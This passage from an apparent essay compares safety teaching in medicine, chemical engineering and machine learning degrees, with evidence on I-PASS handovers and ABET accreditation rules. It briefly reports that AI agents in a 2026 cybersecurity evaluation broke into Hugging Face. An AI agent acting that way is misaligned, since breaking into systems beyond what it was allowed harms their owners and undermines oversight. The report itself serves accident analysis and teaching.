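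The evidence on behavior is weaker than one might expect from 16 studies, because several measured it by asking trainees what they intended to do or had done. In a Dutch study, 33 doctors training in a specialty took a two-day course. Six months later, they were still more willing to report incidents than before the course, but they did not say they had reported more of them.

People can also know the rules and still fall far short of following them. In the one randomized trial that Kirkman and colleagues found, 371 new doctors at two American hospitals took one of two online courses on national safety goals. Both courses raised test scores. In a simulated case afterward with 13 things to get right, such as checking the patient's identity, the doctors who had taken the better course got 4.8 right on average, and the others got 4.2. The control group did not do the simulation, so we can't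 tell how much either course improved the doctors' behavior.

Behavior changed most where the hospital changed something besides the teaching. The residents who began filing 28 reports a quarter were anesthesiologists at one hospital. They had a 90-minute lecture, but their department also told them that it expected reports, discussed the reports at a quarterly conference, and arranged for the safety office to reply almost immediately. Reporting had not declined after seven quarters. At another institution, 680 residents could earn a retirement contribution worth 1.5 percent of their salary, and their reports rose from 6 to 33 a month. Neither study had a comparison group, but increases this large are hard to attribute to chance. The increases also fit with complaints from residents elsewhere that they never hear what happened to their reports.

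### Why so few studies get as far as patients

None of the studies Kirkman and colleagues reviewed looked for patient benefit, so their finding that no study demonstrated it is not evidence that safety courses fail to help patients. Researchers had practical reasons not to look for it.

One of the courses was a three-hour session for 27 surgical residents from 19 hospitals. Each hospital had only one or two of them, working alongside dozens of colleagues who had not attended, so even if all 27 had become much safer doctors, nobody could have seen the improvement in any hospital's figures.

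Measuring the effect of a course taught to everyone at one hospital would still take a lot of patients. Suppose staff errors harm 4.7 of every 100 patients admitted, and a course prevents a tenth of that harm. To have a good chance of detecting the change, researchers would need to check the records of roughly 30,000 admissions before the course and 30,000 after it. If the course prevented 30 percent of the harm, about 3,000 before and 3,000 after would be enough. Few courses are likely to have an effect that large, and checking even 6,000 records costs far more than most courses do.

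Only three of the 26 studies followed up with trainees, though a resident may first use what she learned years after the course, at a different hospital. Most of the studies also compared the same people before and after the course without a control group, so the effect of a staffing change could be mistaken for an effect of the teaching.

Incident reports can't replace a check of the records, because good teaching may increase the number of reports. The 1,169 junior doctors in a British program reported significantly more incidents over the six months after it. Their teachers wanted this, but a chart of reported incidents would make the hospitals seem to have become more dangerous.

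Safety teaching is also limited by how well the methods it teaches work. A 2020 review of randomized trials of continuous quality improvement found that the method's benefits to health care were uncertain, partly because the evaluations were poor. If experienced staff can't reliably improve care with a method, residents who learn it in an afternoon probably can't either.

Other areas of healthcare education have the same gap. *Simulation-based team training in time-critical clinical presentations*, a 2021 review of training for emergency teams, covers 13 studies, none of which measured what happened to patients. *Effects of Palliative Care Education on Healthcare Professional Students*, published in 2026, covers 12 reviews, none of which examined changes in patient care.

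### I-PASS: teaching residents to hand over patients

The strongest evidence that safety teaching can reduce harm comes from I-PASS, a program for residents handing over patients at the end of a shift. The name stands for the five parts of a handover. Here is how a resident might hand over an invented patient, a four-year-old with asthma:

| Part | What the night doctor hears or does |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | She's a "watcher", stable now but likely to get worse |
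| Patient summary | She came in this afternoon and needs her inhaler every three hours |
| Action list | Listen to her lungs at midnight |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | If she needs the inhaler more than every two hours, call intensive care |
| Synthesis by receiver | The night doctor repeats the plan and asks questions |

Without the fourth part, a tired doctor called at 3 am has to work out from scratch whether a dose every 90 minutes is alarming. The fifth part catches mistakes while the day doctor is still there to correct them.

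Amy Starmer and colleagues tested the program at nine children's residency programs in the US and Canada between January 2011 and May 2013, and published the results in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014). At each hospital they counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and counted again during the same six months of the next year. The hospitals started in three waves so an event in any one month would not affect all of them at the same stage. A nurse at each site searched the records and orders five days a week, asked other nurses about problems and collected daily reports from residents. Two physicians then classified each suspected error without knowing whether it had happened before or after the change.

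| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that did not involve an error | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Errors fell by 23 percent and preventable harm by 30 percent, or about one fewer harmed child for every 70 admissions. The small changes in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Harm that occurs without an error should not depend on handovers, and it stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that the hospitals had become safer in general or that nurses were looking less hard for problems. Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

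### Was it the teaching?

The residents got a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play and an online module. The hospitals also changed how residents worked. They required I-PASS for every patient. Seven of the nine built its headings into the electronic medical record, and the other two used a word-processing template. Senior doctors learned to observe handovers and give feedback, and posters reminded everyone of the five parts. Christopher Landrigan, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2014) that the team had found ways to fit patient safety principles into residents' normal workflow.

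ACGME had required formal handover training for all residents since 2010, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary of the study (2014), and 60 percent of the residents said they had received some before I-PASS was introduced. Yet none of the nine hospitals had a standard way of doing handovers, and errors were common. This suggests that teaching alone was not enough, and that the form on the screen and the senior doctor listening in made much of the difference. The workshop may still have helped, since a resident who has never practiced making a contingency plan may leave that box empty or write "monitor closely". Starmer and colleagues introduced everything together, so they could not tell which parts mattered.

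There are other reasons for caution:

- No hospital served as a comparison throughout, and the nurses who collected the data knew whether I-PASS had started. The physicians who classified the errors didn't know, but two of them looking at the same incident agreed only about 70 percent of the time.
- Errors did not fall significantly at three of the nine hospitals, although handovers improved at all of them. One hospital had much the largest fall, from 54 errors per 100 admissions to 30. Without it, the overall fall would have been about 17 percent.
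- More than half of the overall fall came from two categories, "other and multifactorial errors" and errors in taking a patient's history or examining the patient. The second dropped from 43 errors to none. Better handovers could prevent some of these, but a fall to exactly zero makes one wonder whether the nurses had started to record such errors differently.

The parallel improvement in handovers still makes I-PASS the likeliest cause of at least part of the fall. Thirty percent may be an overestimate.

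### Later tests of I-PASS

Starmer and other members of the team then tried the program in 32 hospitals, 12 of them community hospitals, and included doctors who treat adults. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (2023) reports that harmful events linked to handovers fell by nearly half. ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022) makes clear that these were reported events. The earlier study used a better method, having nurses search the records, because a fall in reports can mean either fewer events or less reporting.

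The best-designed independent test found no benefit to patients. *Handoff improvement and adverse event reduction programme implementation in paediatric intensive care units in Argentina* (Jorro-Barón and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of a Spanish version of I-PASS in six children's intensive care units. The units switched to I-PASS at different times, so those still waiting could serve as a comparison. Staff included far more of the required information in their handovers afterward. But the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 events per 1,000 patient-days both with and without the program, and staff did not think communication had improved.

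The margin of error in the Argentine result runs from a 26 percent fall in harm to a 34 percent rise, so a modest benefit is possible, but one as large as in the American study looks unlikely. A benefit may also be hard to show in intensive care, because nurses watch each patient closely and may catch what a poor handover leaves out.

*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, a smaller study, similarly reports better handovers but no notable change in clinical outcomes, possibly because it had too few patients to detect one. Residents also used the contingency plans less over time. Most patients recovering from a routine operation are stable, so the residents may have seen little point in planning for trouble.

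*Effect of a Multispecialty Faculty Handoff Initiative on Safety Culture* (Fitzgerald, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes how I-PASS was extended to 567 senior physicians at Boston Children's Hospital, where it began. Between 2018 and 2020, the score for handovers and transitions on a safety culture survey of the pediatrics department's staff physicians rose from 46 to 54 percent. The survey measured what the doctors thought of handovers, not whether fewer patients came to harm.

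Landrigan still says, in *I-PASS Reduces Harm and Improves Communication*, that harmful errors fall by 30 to 50 percent in almost any setting "when this program is implemented effectively". That condition makes the claim hard to test, because any hospital that doesn't improve might have implemented the program badly. Landrigan and several colleagues also helped found a company that sells hospitals help adopting I-PASS. He says a hospital typically needs two or three years to introduce it, a much larger commitment than a workshop.

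### Evidence in chemical engineering

Studies of safety teaching in chemical engineering have mostly measured what departments teach and what professors expect. Ford and colleagues surveyed both but did not test students. Alexander and Amaya had their students' marks, and Flodman had answers from professors who had attended a workshop. None of them tracked graduates working in plants to see whether they ran better hazard reviews.

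The argument that teaching prevents accidents rests largely on cases like T2 Laboratories, where investigators could identify the missing knowledge. Such cases are a good reason to teach reactive hazards, but the T2 investigation could not show how many engineers with the same gap in their education never had an accident, or how many who had studied runaway reactions had one anyway.

Accident totals won't show whether safety teaching works either. The Chemical Safety Board's 2002 study covers 167 serious reactive accidents between 1980 and mid-2001, or about eight a year. Suppose the ABET rule has by now reached the engineers at a quarter of the plants at risk and halves the number of accidents at those plants. The national total would fall by an eighth, from eight a year to seven. Chance alone typically moves a count of eight up or down by about three, so distinguishing this fall from chance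 would take at least 60 years of records before the rule and 60 after it. Regulations, equipment and the industry would also change greatly over that time.

Researchers could instead work backward from accidents, as epidemiologists do with rare diseases. For each accident, they would choose two or three similar plants that had not had one and compare what the engineers at each plant had studied. The Board already recorded the degrees of T2's owner and engineers, so the extra work would mostly be collecting the same information at the other plants. The effect of training would be hard to separate from other differences, because a company that looks for graduates with process safety training probably also spends more on maintenance. Matching plants by size, age and inspection record would reduce this problem.

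Conduct would be much easier to measure than outcomes. A company that hires from many universities could give all its new engineers the same plant drawing, with a relief valve that is too small for a runaway reaction, and see who notices. It could repeat the test two years later and compare graduates of departments with and without a required process safety course. The engineers would know they were being tested, so the results would be weaker evidence than observations of a real hazard review, but stronger than a survey of professors.

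### What programs can claim

A medical school or engineering department can measure what students learn from a safety course, and how much they retain, by testing them before and after it and again a year later. To claim that students behave more safely, it needs evidence from observing them at work or from records the students did not write themselves, and a comparison group would help a lot.

A course alone is not enough to support a claim that harm has fallen. A hospital that standardizes its handovers, trains its residents to use the new form and counts errors properly may be able to claim that patients are safer. Even then, the evidence supports crediting the combined changes rather than the training alone, and the Argentine trial is a reason for each hospital to check its own results.

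Few hospitals or universities can train everyone at once. If they drew lots for which departments went first, as they could for places at faculty workshops, the departments still waiting would be a fair comparison group for a year or two.

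## The same mechanisms in machine learning programs

Few machine learning departments are required to teach safety, and until departments teach it, nobody can measure whether it changes what their graduates do. By late 2026, however, the field had versions of several mechanisms that chemical engineering and medicine had used.

### The first accreditation rules for AI degrees

In October 2024 ABET made CSAB, which already led its work on computing criteria, responsible for degrees in AI and machine learning too. ABET published draft criteria a year later and took comments until June 2026. Its computing commission approved a revised version in July, and delegates were due to vote on it on 6 November. CSAB expected them to approve it, but it is unclear whether they did. If they did, the criteria take effect in fall 2027.

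The proposed criteria would apply to bachelor's degrees with artificial intelligence, machine learning or a similar term in the title. Students would take at least 42 credit hours of AI and computing, covering seven fundamental topics. The table compares two of those topics, from CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes*, with the chemical engineering clause.

| | Chemical engineering | AI and machine learning |
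|---|---|---|
| Design | "design, analysis, and control of processes, including the hazards associated with these processes" | "Design and implementation of AI solutions" |
| Safety | Part of the design clause | "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI", a separate topic |

The chemical engineering clause ties hazards to what the student designs. An AI department could teach design and responsibility in separate courses, with different teachers and no shared assignment. Carnegie Mellon, which launched the first US bachelor's degree in AI in 2018, requires seven courses in mathematics and statistics and one in ethics, according to *AI Degrees on the Rise*. To follow the chemical engineering model, CSAB would have had to require programs to teach the design and implementation of AI solutions, including their hazards.

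"Responsible" is also vaguer than "hazards". Students can list the hazards of a reactor or a chatbot and check whether a design deals with each one. ABET does not define responsible AI, so a department could satisfy the item with lectures on copyright and biased hiring software, without discussing a model that passes its tests and then fails in use. The broad wording has the advantage of covering discrimination and privacy, which an engineer might not think of as hazards.

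ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025) is more specific about other computing degrees. It requires cybersecurity students to learn to apply ideas such as risk, adversarial thinking and systems thinking, and it requires data science degrees to cover algorithmic fairness. CSAB is the lead society for both fields, so it could have written something similar for AI.

The 2025 draft had only "Ethics and responsible AI", and CSAB added "secure" during the revision. CSAB also added evaluating AI solutions to what graduates must be able to do, alongside designing and implementing them. This second change may matter more, because a department only has to cover a topic, but it has to measure how well its students achieve an outcome and use the results to improve the program. Departments could still interpret "evaluate" as measuring accuracy, but one that asked students to find out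 when a loan model fails, and for whom, would meet the requirement and also teach some safety.

The name of the degree could also matter. ABET reviews software engineering as engineering, so it would presumably treat a degree called "AI engineering" the same way. Engineering graduates must be able to take public health, safety and welfare into account in their designs. The closest requirement for computing graduates is to make judgments based on legal and ethical principles.

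### Rules and guidelines for other computing degrees

CSAB has also proposed a change to the topics required in every accredited computing degree. The list already includes the techniques, skills and tools needed for computing practice, and the new version would add "including the responsible use of artificial intelligence". CSAB says final action is due in fall 2027, after a year of comment.

The proposal is phrased much like the chemical engineering clause, but it is about using AI as a tool. A student who checks a chatbot's code before submitting it is using AI responsibly, yet she may know nothing about how a model she builds could hurt someone.

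CSAB proposed requiring computer science degrees to include "substantial coverage" of artificial intelligence, but its board dropped the idea in February 2025 after public feedback. CSAB did not say what the objections were. If the current proposals pass, accredited computer science departments will have to teach students to use AI responsibly but will not have to teach them how it works.

The 2023 curriculum guidelines from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) divide computer science into 17 areas. The AI area includes a unit on applications and societal impact, and there are separate areas for security and for society, ethics and the profession, but none for safety. The guidelines are advisory, but they can influence accreditation. *The Value of ABET Accreditation to Computing Programs*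 (Oudshoorn, Raj and colleagues) explains that ABET's computer science requirements drew on the 2013 edition and cover a subset of its topics.

Anyone who wants the word "hazards" in the AI criteria would have to persuade CSAB. Its board is appointed by ACM, the IEEE Computer Society, the American Statistical Association and INFORMS, a society for operations research, according to CSAB's *About Us*. AAAI, the main society for AI researchers, is not among them. No computing society combines the roles AIChE had in chemical engineering, where it drafted the accreditation clause, ran the free courses and had the companies as members of its safety center.

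### Which programs seek accreditation

| Bachelor's degree | Accredited programs worldwide, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Computer science | 438 |
| Chemical engineering | 240 |
| Cybersecurity | 42 |
| Data science | 6 |

These figures come from ABET's *Accreditation Statistics* (2026) and cover the commission that reviews most degrees of each type. Almost all US engineering programs are accredited, partly because this makes it easier for graduates to get a license, but computing departments can choose whether to seek accreditation. In 2018, Oudshoorn and colleagues found that 12 of 21 leading US computer science programs had no ABET accreditation. Those 12 included Carnegie Mellon, Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and the University of Washington, while MIT and Berkeley were among the nine that had it. Some programs' status may have changed since.

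Stanford's computer science department used to say on its website that accreditation "has no practical significance whatsoever in computer science". When Fisher asked a Stanford official about this for *Rethinking ABET Accreditation of Computer Science Degree Programs* (2017), the official attributed it to the department's reputation with employers and said accreditation might matter elsewhere. In California, about 60 percent of public universities with a computer science degree had it accredited, compared with 8 percent of private ones.

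AI degrees are spreading much faster than accreditation is likely to. In 2021 five US schools offered an AI major. By April 2026 there were 78 majors and 103 minors, and the new criteria would not apply to the minors. Universities can also teach AI as a track within another degree. Liwa University in the United Arab Emirates has an AI track that ABET accredited under its information technology criteria, according to Gulf News' *A new academic achievement for Liwa University*. Cybersecurity gives some idea of how fast accreditation might spread. ABET was still developing cybersecurity criteria in 2018, and by 2025 its computing commission had accredited 42 bachelor's programs in the field.

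The programs that do seek accreditation seldom lose it. Of the 129 computing programs that ABET fully reviewed in the 2025 statistics, 111 needed no follow-up before their next full review and none lost accreditation. This may mean that weak departments fix their problems or don't apply. Either way, a department that covers "responsible AI" only superficially probably runs little risk of losing accreditation.

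The criteria would matter most at less famous universities. Their graduates are more likely to join a small company with no safety team, like T2 Laboratories. A prestigious department can ignore ABET, but it is also more likely to have a professor who wants to teach safety.

Some universities already promise safety content in their new degrees. RIT (2026) lists the security of AI among the core courses of a degree that began this fall, and Rose-Hulman (2026) wants its AI majors to research guardrails for safe systems. Missouri S&T's degree, due to start in fall 2027, will teach "responsible AI practices", according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Missouri S&T will soon offer the state's first undergraduate degree* (2026). These announcements are meant to attract students, so they give little indication of how much time each subject will get. They suggest, though, that many departments could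 meet the new item without changing anything.

ABET can now also reach people who never take a degree in the subject. In March 2026 it launched a review of short courses and digital badges (ABET, 2026). The review takes about five months, and the recognition lasts three years. Purdue's online AI programs were among the first to use it. Reviewers check whether a course delivers what its provider promises, so a course could presumably pass without covering safety if the provider never promised to cover it.

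### Teaching material from companies and nonprofits

Professors can use plenty of free material on machine learning safety without anyone's approval. Google DeepMind's safety team published a course in February 2025 with about 75 minutes of short talks and exercises. The Center for AI Safety made the ML Safety Course and has a free online textbook. The nonprofit BlueDot Impact runs mentored group courses on governance and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend).

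The main difference from chemical engineering is who checks the material. Professors, company engineers and AIChE staff served on the SAChE committee, and the companies shared the cost. AI companies and nonprofits mostly publish their own courses. DeepMind's course, for example, explains DeepMind's approach, which is useful to learn, but a student who takes only that course hears one company's view of which risks matter.

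The nearest equivalent to CCPS is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It works on safety research, good practice and sharing information between companies. It could pay for course modules and let a university committee edit them. That committee would need to include nonprofits and critics of the companies, because the Forum's members, like chemical companies, have an interest in how students think about regulation.

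AI companies also give universities their products. Google and OpenAI have both offered students free use of their paid chatbots for limited periods. Students may well keep using whichever chatbot they learned on, just as chemical engineers may keep using the relief-valve software they learned on. If ABET requires every computing degree to cover the responsible use of AI, companies will probably offer ready-made lessons on that too, using their own products as examples.

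Professors can avoid relying on one supplier by inviting several. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week elective on AI safety at a Japanese university, with three invited talks and speakers from industry and nonprofits. The 35 students did no programming. In teams, they picked a failure, such as a chatbot inventing facts, then proposed a way to test for it and one or two ways to reduce it. For the final project, each team also had to say who might be harmed and what result would count as success. This is close to a hazard analysis, and students can do it without writing code.

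After the course, 19 of the students answered a survey. Sixteen said they had at least somewhat achieved the aim of learning to reason about ethics and safety, and two said they had not achieved it at all. Tan and colleagues didn't test them, so the survey mainly shows that the students liked the course and felt they had learned from it.

Tan and colleagues also looked at AI safety courses elsewhere, including those at Stanford, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon, three of the universities that had no accreditation for computer science in 2018. At Berkeley, students run the course. So far, interested professors and students have done more than any accreditor to get AI safety taught, but a student who isn't interested can probably graduate from any of these universities without studying it.

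### Accidents with no permanent investigator

No permanent body investigates AI accidents in general, and nobody has the job of telling universities what those accidents reveal about their courses. The closest US equivalent is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates some crashes involving automated vehicles.

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Uber's designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

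A machine learning professor could teach a good class from this. At 40 miles per hour, the car covered about 100 meters in 5.6 seconds, and hard braking can stop a car at that speed in about 25 meters. Students could work out what the software should have kept when the label changed, and what the car should do when it has detected an object but not identified it. They would see that a more accurate classifier was only one of several possible remedies.

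The Board sent its recommendations to Uber, federal and state authorities, and an association of vehicle administrators. It sent none to universities or ABET, unlike the Chemical Safety Board after T2.

When an AI accident happens outside transport, the public mostly depends on what companies and the outsiders they cooperate with choose to publish. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, each published a report on it, and both reports could be useful in class. But METR can't demand records from a company that would rather not provide them, as a federal accident board can. OpenAI's report also has the same weakness as Union Carbide's film about Bhopal, because in both a company describes its own accident.

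Teachers can find shorter accounts in the AI Incident Database, a free public collection built largely from news stories. These accounts show the variety of things that go wrong, but they rarely explain the technical cause. The Chemical Safety Board's videos became so popular with engineering professors because they do explain it. A government could give an existing accident board the power to investigate AI accidents, and ask it to consider in each investigation whether education was among the causes.

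### What employers ask for

Public statements about what AI employers want tend to focus on using AI. In the think tank commentary *Universities Must Rethink AI Education for the AI Economy*, Kertai says that employers increasingly look for people who can combine AI with knowledge of their own field, but gives no figures and doesn't discuss demand for safety skills. RIT says that the needs of industry informed its degree, so some employers may have asked for the core course on security, but RIT doesn't say so in its announcement.

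Employers may care more about accreditation than professors do. Fisher surveyed the industrial advisory board at California Polytechnic State University in San Luis Obispo, and 22 of its 38 members replied. A majority thought it important or essential that their computer science hires came from an accredited program, and 40 percent said it made a difference to the salary they offered. More than half of the faculty thought accreditation had little or no value to employers. The board members had chosen to advise a university with accredited degrees, so other employers are probably less enthusiastic.

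Technology companies can change what students study without going through an accreditor. Computer science students spend months practicing programming puzzles because large companies use them in interviews. If those companies instead asked candidates to find a serious flaw in a test report, such as test examples that were also in the training data, students would practice finding flaws. A few companies could do this within a year, and the change would reach students at Stanford as well as at the universities that ABET accredits.

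A license would have much less effect. NCEES, which runs the engineering licensing exams, introduced a software exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after 81 people had taken it. Software developers can work without a license, so few had a reason to take it. RIT's AI students will spend two periods in paid work, but nobody regularly inspects the companies where students train.

The last column of the table shows what machine learning had in late 2026.

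| Mechanism | Chemical engineering | Medicine and nursing | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free teaching material | SAChE courses, which companies help to pay for and professors help to write | WHO's guide; IHI's courses, free to students until 2025 | Many courses, mostly under the sole control of the company or nonprofit that made them |
| Accreditation | A clause on hazards since 2011 | Safety competencies for residents and standards for nursing schools | First AI criteria, subject to the November vote; optional, and many leading departments don't take part |
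| Licensing examinations | A few safety questions on an exam most graduates skip | Compulsory exams with some safety questions | None |
| Inspection of the workplace | None | Visits to teaching hospitals from 2012 to 2025 | None |
| Accident investigation | A federal board that has addressed universities | Mostly the hospitals themselves | A federal board for some vehicle crashes; otherwise mostly company reports |
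| Employer demand | Companies complained about graduates' knowledge but hired them anyway | Some hospitals train new nurses in the same competencies | Mostly for skill in using AI |
| Prepared teachers | Workshops at company plants | Courses for faculty, though shortages remain | A shortage of teachers even for ordinary AI courses |
| Student demand | Little sign of it | Student chapters of IHI's Open School | Student-run courses at some universities |

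## Why chemical engineering and medicine may be poor models

Machine learning departments could copy every mechanism that chemical engineering and medicine used and still get worse results, because the subject, the job market and the hazards are different. Some objections to using these fields as models are about teaching, while others come from a wider argument over whether AI researchers should use safety engineering methods at all.

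### The argument over borrowing from safety engineering

Several prominent researchers favor applying safety engineering to AI. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, treats AI safety as part of safety engineering and draws lessons from airplanes and nuclear power plants. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which 96 experts wrote ahead of a summit in Paris, calls safety and reliability engineering "particularly relevant". Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, claims developers can fit machine learning into the ordinary safety process, which runs from defining where a system will operate to certifying it.

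Researchers in system safety, the branch of safety engineering that studies how people, organizations and technology interact, also want AI to borrow from other fields. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) criticize the assumption that AI is so new that researchers must reinvent safety from scratch. They argue that people knew about the risks behind disasters such as Bhopal beforehand, and that organizations failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. This weakens the case for changing a syllabus, because more teaching about a hazard doesn't help an engineer whose boss overrules her. But nobody at T2 Laboratories seems to have known about the second reaction, and teaching probably helps most with accidents of that kind.

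Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, goes further and calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron. Like the instructors at Carnegie Mellon, he treats safety as a property of the whole system, not the model, so nobody can call a model safe without knowing where people will use it. For example, airlines can safely use weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. But a very accurate face recognition system can do great harm if a government uses it to persecute a minority. For many safety-critical uses, Dobbe would choose a simpler model or none. A course based on his ideas would teach when not to use a large model, while one based on Dietterich's would teach how to test the model better.

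Others doubt that the methods carry over unchanged. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examine safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Lee and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases assume a precise specification and known ways of failing, whereas developers find out what a large model can do only after training it. They want to adapt the method for AI. Safety engineers have had to adapt their methods before. According to *From Silos to Systems*, methods from the 1940s that analyzed one component at a time worked poorly once software arrived, and STPA was a response to that problem.

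*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) raises a different worry, that treating the field as a branch of safety engineering limits what research can count as AI safety. The paper discusses a broader definition that includes any work on reducing harm from AI, such as discrimination.

Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity. McDermid and Jia noted in 2020 that AI researchers and safety engineers both ran events on "AI safety" but rarely attended each other's. Almost all of the argument is also about engineering methods, so someone could think that fault trees are useless for chatbots and still want an accreditor to require teaching on how chatbots fail.

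### Teaching a subject that is still unsettled

T2's engineers could have looked up the danger in free guidance on reactive hazards. A machine learning student often has nothing comparable to consult. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) cites other researchers who describe alignment research as lacking established theories, methods and concepts. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) adds that the field has no base rates for the failures researchers fear and no workable list of them. An engineer can use records of other pumps to estimate how often a water pump will stop, but no such records exist for a new kind of model.

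Medicine also began teaching patient safety with few tested methods. ACGME required handover training several years before the I-PASS results came out. This is a reason not to wait for certainty, but also a warning, because errors were still common after that training. A machine learning department could spend ten years teaching techniques that turn out not to work. It can limit this risk by telling students which methods have evidence behind them. Accreditors can help by requiring programs to teach hazards rather than specific techniques, as ABET did in chemical engineering. ABET's clause doesn't mention HAZOP, so departments can change methods without waiting for a new rule.

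Some methods are ready to teach now. Dietterich points out that developers usually gather training data from wherever they can get it, so the data may barely cover the conditions that matter. He suggests searching for the conditions where a model fails and then correcting for how rare they are. Suppose fog covers the runway in one landing out of 1,000, and a student tests a program that finds runways in camera images. She simulates 1,000 landings, half of them in fog, and the program misses the runway in 100 of the foggy ones. She has made fog 500 times as common as it really is, so each of those failures counts for only 1/500:

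failure rate from fog = 100 × (1/500) ÷ 1,000 = 1 landing in 5,000

If she had drawn 1,000 landings at random, she would have expected only one to be foggy and would probably have seen no failures. Dietterich describes a real test of a runway detector in which 57 percent of the samples chosen by a targeted search were failures, compared with 0.6 percent of random samples.

In a talk for the Carnegie Council, a US ethics nonprofit, Kush Varshney of IBM Research described machine learning versions of four general strategies from engineering.

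| Strategy | Engineering example | Machine learning version |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Fill a blimp with helium instead of hydrogen | Use a model simple enough for people to inspect |
| Safe fail | The train stops if the driver lets go of a switch | Pass uncertain cases to a person |
| Safety reserve | Make a boiler's wall thicker than it needs to be | Train the model to cope with worse data than expected |
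| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training and posted warnings | Publish the data so outsiders can look for hazards |

A professor could teach this table in an hour and spend the rest of the week on its trade-offs, since a simpler model may be less accurate. Students could also argue about where the table applies. Varshney doesn't consider choosing which news story to show someone a safety issue, because a mistake does little harm, but a chapter in Carnegie Mellon University's textbook on machine learning products says developers should take seriously the mental health problems that social media feeds can contribute to.

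Students can contribute to unsettled parts of the subject. One project from the seven-week course that Tan and colleagues taught in Japan became a peer-reviewed workshop paper at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

### A profession without a gate

Nobody needs a license to build a machine learning system. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, treats this as one of several ways in which AI development differs from medicine. Doctors share the goal of improving the patient's health, have centuries of professional norms, and can lose their license for negligence. The Association for Computing Machinery can at most expel a member, who can then keep working. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the association's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. Proposals to license computing professionals have had little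 uptake.

Most chemical engineers, like most machine learning engineers, hold no license, yet safety still became part of their degrees. Chemical engineering is also a better counterexample than medicine to Mittelstadt's point about shared aims, because chemical engineers mostly work for shareholders and have no patient to put first.

This reply deals with the lack of a license, but the lack of a common degree is a bigger obstacle. Almost every US chemical engineering program is accredited, so ABET's requirements reach nearly everyone who enters the profession. People come to machine learning from physics, statistics or online courses, and an accreditor of degrees can't reach many of them.

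Mittelstadt suggests licensing only the developers of high-risk systems, such as face recognition for the police. That would keep the number of licenses manageable, but someone would have to write an exam, and safety can end up as a small part of it, as the engineering exams show. Another possibility is for the institutions that use the models to set the requirements. A hospital already decides who may operate there, and it can also decide who builds or buys software for its wards. If it required safety training, the requirement would also apply to developers who taught themselves from online videos.

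### Twenty-seven years from Bhopal to a rule

ABET approved its clause on hazards almost 27 years after Bhopal. The design behind today's chatbots dates from 2017, so a rule that took as long would not arrive until the 2040s. Dobbe notes that safety norms for new technologies have often taken many decades to mature. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer whose work underlies much of system safety, has remarked that standards can take years. *Engineering a Safer World*, a LessWrong post named after her book, quotes that remark and describes slow oversight as especially harmful in a field that moves as fast as AI.

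The twenty-seven years overstate how slowly the accreditor acted, however. The Chemical Safety Board made its recommendation in 2009, and ABET acted about two years later. Much of the delay in chemical engineering came before anyone with standing had asked for a specific change. Nursing took about three years to get from the first meetings on the new competencies to national standards. CSAB has moved at a similar pace on AI degrees. It took responsibility for them when ChatGPT was less than two years old, and its criteria could take effect three years after that at the earliest.

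Three years is a long time for course content, and a student who starts a degree in 2027 will normally graduate in 2031. Anything an accreditor requires should therefore still be useful several years later. The idea that safeguards must fail independently will probably last that long. A list of prompts that trick one company's chatbot belongs in free online material, which a professor can replace over a weekend, because it will probably go out of date sooner. Chemical engineering works in much the same way. Its accreditation criteria cover hazards in seven words, and the Chemical Safety Board supplies new accident videos.

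### When a few companies build the largest models

If only a handful of companies build the most capable systems, training their staff may achieve more than changing hundreds of degree programs. The LessWrong post quotes Leveson as saying that it is much better for company management to take responsibility for safety than for government to have to step in. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists better safety and ethics training for machine learning practitioners, with organizations sharing their expertise, as a possible policy.

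Large chemical companies could also train their own engineers, but that didn't help T2. Many people who work with AI are in T2's position because they build products on other companies' models. Lee and colleagues point out that a model's owner can change it without notice. Suppose a clinic's booking assistant passes every test in March, but in April the supplier updates the underlying model, and the assistant now sometimes offers a routine appointment to a patient who mentions chest pain. The clinic's only developer has to know that the March tests no longer count, and no one at the model company is likely to teach her that. Dobbe adds that outsourcing software distances the people who write it from the people who understand the setting where it will be used.

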